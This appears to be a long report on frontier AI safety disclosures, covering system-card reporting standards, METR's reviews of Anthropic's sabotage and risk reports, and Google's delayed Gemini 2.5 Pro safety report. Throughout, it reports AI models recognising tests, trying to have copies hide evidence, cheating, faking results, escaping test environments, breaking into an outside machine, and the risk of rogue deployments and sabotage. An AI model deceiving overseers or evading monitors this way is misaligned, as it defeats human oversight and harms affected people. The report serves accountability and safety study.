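5. The threshold that would change the developer's conclusion, set before the test. Suppose a developer says in advance that a score below 60% rules out a dangerous ability, and the model scores 63%. The developer then has to explain the result or test further. If it had named no threshold, it could decide afterwards that 65% was the right one.
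6. The version of the model and the safeguards that were switched on. An early version may be weaker than the one customers get, and a filter that blocks dangerous answers can make a model look less capable than it would be once someone got around the filter.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* handles the last of these well, explaining that the testers used a representative launch candidate and that OpenAI had switched off its filters for biological risks. Readers can then treat the scores as evidence of what the model knows rather than of how well the filters work. Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability, though. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed them had damaged the model.

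A model's name may not identify its version. ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* says Anthropic released a much improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, without explaining what had changed. Some developers began calling it Claude 3.6 to avoid confusion.

Some of these details could help an attacker or a competitor. STREAM lets a developer withhold them if an independent body, such as a government institute, reviews them and publicly confirms that it has done so. The public still has to trust that body, but doesn't have to rely on the developer alone.

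STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could earn full marks for accurately describing a useless test, but readers would then have the information they need to criticise it.

### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met any of the remaining seven.

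Individual tests did worse than these totals suggest, because each report supplied details that the others left out. OpenAI's best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. No test in Google's report met more than five.

Details missing from a published result could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 was probably better than o1 despite their equal scores on the easier version.

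Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts, so a reader could see that the new model was better, but not whether it was good enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

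Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. It described the subject of the questions in general terms but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether answering them required planning or just recalling facts.

None of the three reports included an example question from any of these tests, full details of elicitation or a clear account of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. Caution about dangerous information is a weak excuse for the missing examples, because *Issue Brief*, from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends publishing one question per test with hazardous details removed.

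The scoring relied partly on judgement, and all three scorers had helped write the standard. Two of them usually scored each test separately before the group settled their disagreements, and the companies could object to the results. The reports came out before STREAM, so they couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had become more detailed over time, and their scores don't measure the quality of 2026 system cards.

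### When a model recognises the test

Even a complete report can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors.

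This weakens good results more than bad ones. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. In the other 20% it behaves as it would with real users, and misbehaves 5% of the time. The developer would report misbehaviour in 1% of tests:

0.2 × 5% = 1%

The rate among real users would be five times higher. A bad result is harder to dismiss, because a model that misbehaves when it detects that it is being observed may well do the same when it is not. The exception is a model that treats the test as a game in which any behaviour is allowed, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done. Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar problem, since a model that recognised one could deliberately do badly.

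METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had detected and shared the incidents, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. This argument is limited because clumsy deception is easier to catch than skilful deception. METR acknowledges this and writes that a later model with a much cleaner record could worry it more, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

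Outsiders can't settle the matter with an ordinary pre-release test. METR says they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. But a developer could report how often a model mentioned being tested, and whether testers had read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR had access to that reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. It praised OpenAI for not training the model to make its reasoning look better, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

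### Finding the information and using it

The details that readers need are often hard to find. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A researcher who wants to compare results on the same test across a hundred models therefore has to search each document separately.

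The Atlas also scores how complete the documentation is, but these scores deserve less weight than the counts. Three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The method put xAI among the best companies, at about 80%, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses different criteria and human scorers, gave xAI 14 out of 100.

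Many model cards also leave out important subjects. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 sets of ethical guidelines with ten model cards. All ten cards described the quality of data or test results, but developers rarely explained how they protected people from harm, and they wrote little about fairness or users' control over the system. Ten cards are a small sample, and most were for openly shared models rather than the largest commercial ones.

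Different readers also want different things. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who make or advise on policy:

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

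Users who knew about system cards also found them less useful than builders did. They mostly wanted to know whether an answer was accurate, where it came from and what would happen to their private data. They can't learn any of this from a system card's biology scores. When asked to imagine asking a chatbot about health, 44% of users put the system's limits among the three most useful things to know, compared with 12% for a low-stakes question. A short warning when they ask about health would help them more than a longer system card.

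The survey measured what people thought was available, not what companies had published. Of the 400 respondents, 121 didn't know whether the AI tool they used had independent audits. The team recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so this group may know more about AI than policymakers in general.

Winecoff and Bogen similarly concluded, after reviewing 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 studies of how such documents work in practice, that no single document serves every reader well. A technical report can give specialists the runs, prompts and baselines they need to check a claim, while a legislator needs a shorter account of what the result means. The shorter account must still include the uncertainty, because otherwise a summary of METR's evaluation could report only the figure of 11.3 hours.

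Corporate customers, who bear some of a model's risks, may have the best reason to look for a system card. When Smith and colleagues asked builders to imagine choosing between AI models for a product, 77% put at least one item such as an audit, a benchmark or public documentation among the three most useful features. Only 56% had done so when judging a chatbot's answer to an everyday question.

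## An outside evaluator's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most readers of a safety disclosure see only what the developer published. Since August 2025, Anthropic has given METR much more, including unredacted drafts of its risk reports and answers to follow-up questions. METR is skilled enough to find faults in these reports, so its reviews are a good test of what a capable audience with unusual access can achieve.

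### How a risk report argues

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that lead to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The report was written as practice for duties that Anthropic might later add to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The report considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 could do such damage, including poisoning the training data of future models and hiding weaknesses in code. For each, it listed the obstacles the model would face. Three general claims supported the whole argument: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

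Some invented numbers show why the second claim matters so much. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that it could carry out a plot, and a 10% chance that the company's monitoring would miss the plot. If these are independent, the overall risk is:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

But a model able to carry out the plot may also be able to hide it. If monitoring always missed such a model, the risk would be 1 in 200.

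In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and made risk reports a central part of it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A risk report that found inadequate safeguards would therefore not commit Anthropic to pause if a competitor were close behind.

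### October 2025: the pilot report

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full draft, the redacted version, a draft review by an internal team of critics and samples of earlier test data. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing out deceptive thoughts. Such penalties can teach a model to hide those thoughts.

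Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about this in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone who read only the public report would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

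The discovery was also relevant to the main dispute. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to hide complex reasoning would have revealed any deceptive motive somewhere. METR objected that deception might not require complex reasoning, since a model could learn in training to recognise a test, or not to mention a forbidden shortcut, without writing down why. METR thought this unlikely to be a serious problem in Opus 4, whose abilities were limited, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

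Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. These totals don't measure the improvement exactly, because METR also added some new issues.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which covered details of how the company filtered its data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the state of its internal research. METR judged the redactions justified on balance, since most of the removed details would have helped competitors and added little to public understanding. The one important gap it found was that the public draft did not explain how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a description of the kind of evidence it had shared,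 but not the figures. Outside review of redactions is useful because readers can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or a weak argument.

METR still had to trust a good deal of what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It had permission to interview employees privately about the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

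### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, monitoring and inspections of the model's inner workings. METR's evaluators marked themselves "uncertain" about this claim in their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

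METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that the scenarios were artificial, even though Anthropic generated new ones for each run. Outsiders had also seen low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, so it might have missed something worse. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

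METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions and a draft review. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had attributed dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when they could also arise at other stages of training. In the other, METR had asked for clearer claims about the abilities sabotage would require, so that someone could test whether the model had them.

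The objections to the alignment assessment remained. Anthropic could fix a vague claim by rewriting it, but to resolve these objections, METR wanted new research into how often the model recognised that it was being tested and how this affected its behaviour.

Anthropic left some of its answers to METR out of its public report. Opus 4.6 had done unusually well in a test of completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably worse. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. The public learned of the problem from METR's review.

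Anthropic made five redactions this time. METR accepted all of them as reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic had removed a passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the stated reason should also mention operational security.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about the model's risk in March, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

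### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers one part of a broader report that Anthropic produced in February. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research in any field was therefore very low. METR replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

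Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that those tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

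METR found serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" would not have had a chance to correct the mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

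The wording could have influenced the answers too. Employees read in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because its own trials with programmers had shown that this is difficult.

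Anthropic's correspondence also showed that the company had wrongly counted one of the five employees as a no, even though that person had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR had missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could become dangerously fast without full automation. For example, AI systems could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the direction of research. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without explaining why AI could not automate, say, dangerous biological research first.

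METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it dropped that objection from an updated version of its review, but it kept its finding that the evidence was inadequate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone.

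This was the most critical of the three reviews, but it had limited practical force. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and finer-grained answers, but it could not require one. The report also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then, so the review couldn't show whether that model was safe.

### A break-in that nobody had noticed

METR's March and May conclusions depended partly on the absence of serious incidents, but one had already occurred. In January 2026, a configuration error gave an early version of Opus 4.6 internet access during a hacking exercise. The model broke into another organisation's machine, obtained administrator access and viewed someone's personal information, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

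Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, so METR could not have considered it in its reviews. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, and that finding all four required scanning about 481 million transcripts.

The incident weakens any argument that relies on a clean record, because a company may have no known incidents only because it hasn't looked hard enough. METR had raised this in October 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers. The incident doesn't refute those reviews, though, since it happened in a test before the model's release, and Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that the model appeared to think the machine was part of the exercise.

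Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. In July, METR had proposed that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to trace misbehaviour to its cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. As of 23 November 2026, METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the Anthropic incidents, but the page leaves out some of METR's reports, so this is weak evidence that METR had not published one.

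### Four developers in one report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The report was METR's own assessment, unlike the reviews of Anthropic's reports, which started from the developer's argument. It also covered unreleased models, which a system card might not describe until much later.

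METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow within months. According to The Decoder, the report also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their test environments or faked results.

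The public report did not require the companies' approval, which METR considered a meaningful improvement. But METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. If a company with alarming results had done so, readers of the report on the other companies would not have known that it had taken part.

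METR also disclosed how it had held back. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. METR explained that its work relies on good relationships with developers. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but a customer or regulator would want such a report to compare the companies.

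### Who controls the review

The terms have varied from one project to the next:

| Project | What the company could do | What happened to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redact the review or veto its publication | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
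| Automated research section, May 2026 | Redact the review or veto its publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withdraw silently, or redact its own non-public information | METR removed some supporting details |

METR published its harshest review while Anthropic could have vetoed it, which is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would have let METR publish a finding that threatened a major release. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if either had never appeared. That made a veto riskier to use than the option to withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report.

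Access is a bigger concern than money. METR's *Featured Research* page says it accepts no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it access to models and free use of them. But a nonprofit that specialises in testing frontier models needs access to them, and each company decides whether to grant it. Anthropic can also replace METR as a reviewer much more easily than METR can replace Anthropic as a source of frontier models to test.

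Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report without waiting for management. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and made embedded outside evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI promised to do something similar. A month later six METR employees had desks and company laptops at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

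Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. The terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

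Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't remove them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would inevitably leave some unread.

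Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will itself pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would find hard to meet.

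METR's next publications on Anthropic came from projects that began before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could still veto publication, although it made no redactions.

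The other project had much better access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

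The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the pilot review a year earlier, the redactions had been small and mostly marginal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the new redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The second reason makes his defence stronger, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk METR was assessing. But it also means the public may have to rely more on METR's judgement as METR's evidence improves.

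The same project let METR return to automated research, the subject of its May review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that as of the autumn Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

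Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own thresholds, and McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands. Anthropic had written in its February risk report that it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not automate research.

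## The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Anthropic had agreed to answer METR's questions, but Google's critics had no such agreement. They could point to Google's public promises, which no regulator or court was responsible for enforcing.

### What Google had promised

The main promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I), and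 to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

The text sets no deadline for a report on a model and doesn't define deployment. A company may use no outside testers if it explains why. It may also withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government. For Google, that is the US government, although Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, has its headquarters in London. One heading says the companies "are accountable" for developing AI safely, but the paragraph beneath it covers only internal governance. No outside body has the right to demand an explanation, so the arrangement lacks the forum that Bovens's account of accountability requires alongside an actor.

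Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish a report with every major public release of a model more powerful than the current state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The reports were to include adversarial testing and, where responsible, tests for dangerous capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, since Google claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". But Google had made this promise to the Biden administration, and by March 2025 the Trump administration was in office and wanted much lighter regulation.

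### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune magazine that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports an apparent breach of Google's promises |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card that doesn't mention outside testers |
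| 28 April | 34 | Google adds dangerous-capability results and mentions unnamed outside testers |
| 29 August | 157 | 60 UK lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its commitments |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model's benchmark scores with those of its competitors, but gave safety results only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's safety policies in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, which could mean a drop from 10% to 6.4% or from 4% to 0.4%. The main safety limitations Google listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The card contained no results on weapons or hacking. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called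 the card "meager".

The results that arrived on 28 April were more useful. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in a version updated on 9 May, states that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a significant risk of severe harm. But it had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google thought that a model released in the next few months might reach the critical level. Google was therefore testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. A government agency that defends against hackers would have wanted to know this on 25 March.

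Google wrote that outside testers had examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it published only its own results. This mattered most for chemistry, because Google's own experts had not assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions about chemical weapons. Readers had only multiple-choice scores, and the outside testers' chemistry findings stayed private. Google promised a fuller technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and published it in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

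The activist group PauseAI organised the lawmakers' letter, whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as when the public gets access to a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name outside testers and say when they tested. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and with the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It admitted that AISI had received the model only after the release. In April, Fortune had asked about AISI and got no answer.

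### A broken promise or an early release

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I by publishing its first report weeks after the release and leaving out external testing. It also accuses Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part, even when reporters asked.

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release and that Google had already run safety tests. She said such releases let the company release a model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, and that a model card would follow at the full launch.

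This distinction would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred users, but within days Google had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME, because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Calling a model experimental doesn't reduce the help it can give someone planning a cyberattack. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes fail.

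Google has a better defence in the wording of the commitments. They set no deadline, so a delay of 22 or 34 days is not clearly a breach. Paragraph I requires companies to consider outside evaluations only as appropriate, so giving AISI the model late did not in itself violate it. Google's position is weakest on paragraph VIII, because it didn't explain the British government's role until 29 August, and then did so in a statement to a magazine. But the paragraph doesn't specify when or where a company must explain this. The critics are right about the purpose of the commitments, because a report published after the public has the model is too late to inform the decision to release it, but their claim of an explicit violation is harder to prove.

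### The dates that Google left out

When Google ran the tests is a more serious question than when it published the results. Paragraph I clearly requires a risk assessment before deployment. In April, Google told Fortune that its pre-release testing had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google uses other names for its dangerous-capability tests, which belong to its Frontier Safety Framework. The first model card did list the framework's tests among those "held prior to release". By the May version, Google had dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework's tests to a separate section.

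In that section, Google explained that it was already confident from tests on Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets its warning thresholds well below the critical levels. If a model stays under a threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. By this reasoning, it could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before testing it for dangerous capabilities and still followed its framework. The change of wording doesn't show that this happened, since an editor may have cut the phrase for another reason.

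The public would have seen the same documents on the same dates whether Google finished the tests on 20 March and spent five weeks writing them up or started them on 1 April, a week after the release. In April, Bankston suggested that Google either hadn't finished testing or had a new policy of withholding results until the full launch. Google could have settled this by publishing the dates of the tests.

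Outsiders also didn't know when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model, or what they had found. Fortune had asked whether the US government's AI Safety Institute had tested it too, but TIME's account of Google's August reply doesn't mention that institute. It was therefore unclear whether Google had shared anything with its home government, which the Seoul text singles out.

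Some of the published numbers also changed. In the April card, the model's violations in text had fallen by 3.6 points and its violations in response to images by 4.2. In the May card, the figures for the same model and baseline were 7.0 and 0.8. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets and attributed the change to better tests. That explanation may well have been right, but nobody outside Google could check it.

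The missing results turned out to be mostly reassuring, apart from the cyberattack warning. Silence about results therefore doesn't always mean they are bad, and readers who assumed the worst in early April would have been wrong.

### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI and xAI had made the same commitments in Seoul. OpenAI had already released Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late, the same delay as for Google's first card. It released GPT-4.1 in April and decided not to publish a safety report for it, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI could cite their text in its defense, while Google could not. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and Kahn and Nolan point out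 that nobody outside the company could know whether the new model had crossed risk thresholds that GPT-4o had stayed below. xAI released Grok 4 in July and, according to TIME, had still not published a safety report by 29 August. Google's critics could at least examine its late report and ask about what was missing.

### What the criticism could cost Google

Bad publicity counts as a sanction in the broad sense of the word. Google received some, but it kept the model on the market throughout. In Lindstedt and Naurin's terms, the journalists had made exposure almost certain, but the penalty stayed small. Bad publicity could matter more to a company that depends on a reputation for safety, or whose business customers read the news before renewing a contract. The coverage in Fortune and TIME doesn't mention any customer who left Google over the report.

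To put pressure on Google DeepMind, PauseAI planned its biggest protest to date for 30 June. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which announced the protest, expected more than 100 people. The letter two months later carried more weight because lawmakers can change the law. But the signatories were acting as individuals, and a letter can't compel a company to produce test records. A parliamentary committee could at least have called witnesses. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since reportedly delayed its plans for regulation.

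This kind of pressure also falls unevenly, because it can depend on which companies are near the campaigners, whereas a fine for late publication would not. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

### What Google published for later models

Google handled its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, much better. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced its release "in preview" on 18 November 2025 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. This time the preview label did not delay the safety report, which The Stack quoted in what appears to be launch-day coverage.

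Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also includes what outside testers found in each area of risk. They found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances, although Google's experts thought this was unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was too poor at hiding its actions. The outside testers had worked on a similar earlier version, and Google explained why it thought the difference didn't matter. In Google's own tests, the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

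The report calls the testers only "third party evaluator(s)". Google named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode elsewhere, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch. IT Brief UK adds that AISI had taken part in the safety reviews. But readers can't tell which organisation made a given finding, so they don't know which one to ask about it.

| Model | What Google published | Date it gives |
|---|---|---|
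| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Model card | 1 August 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Model card and separate safety report | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card | February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Model card | Updated 2 September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Model card | Updated 13 October 2026 |

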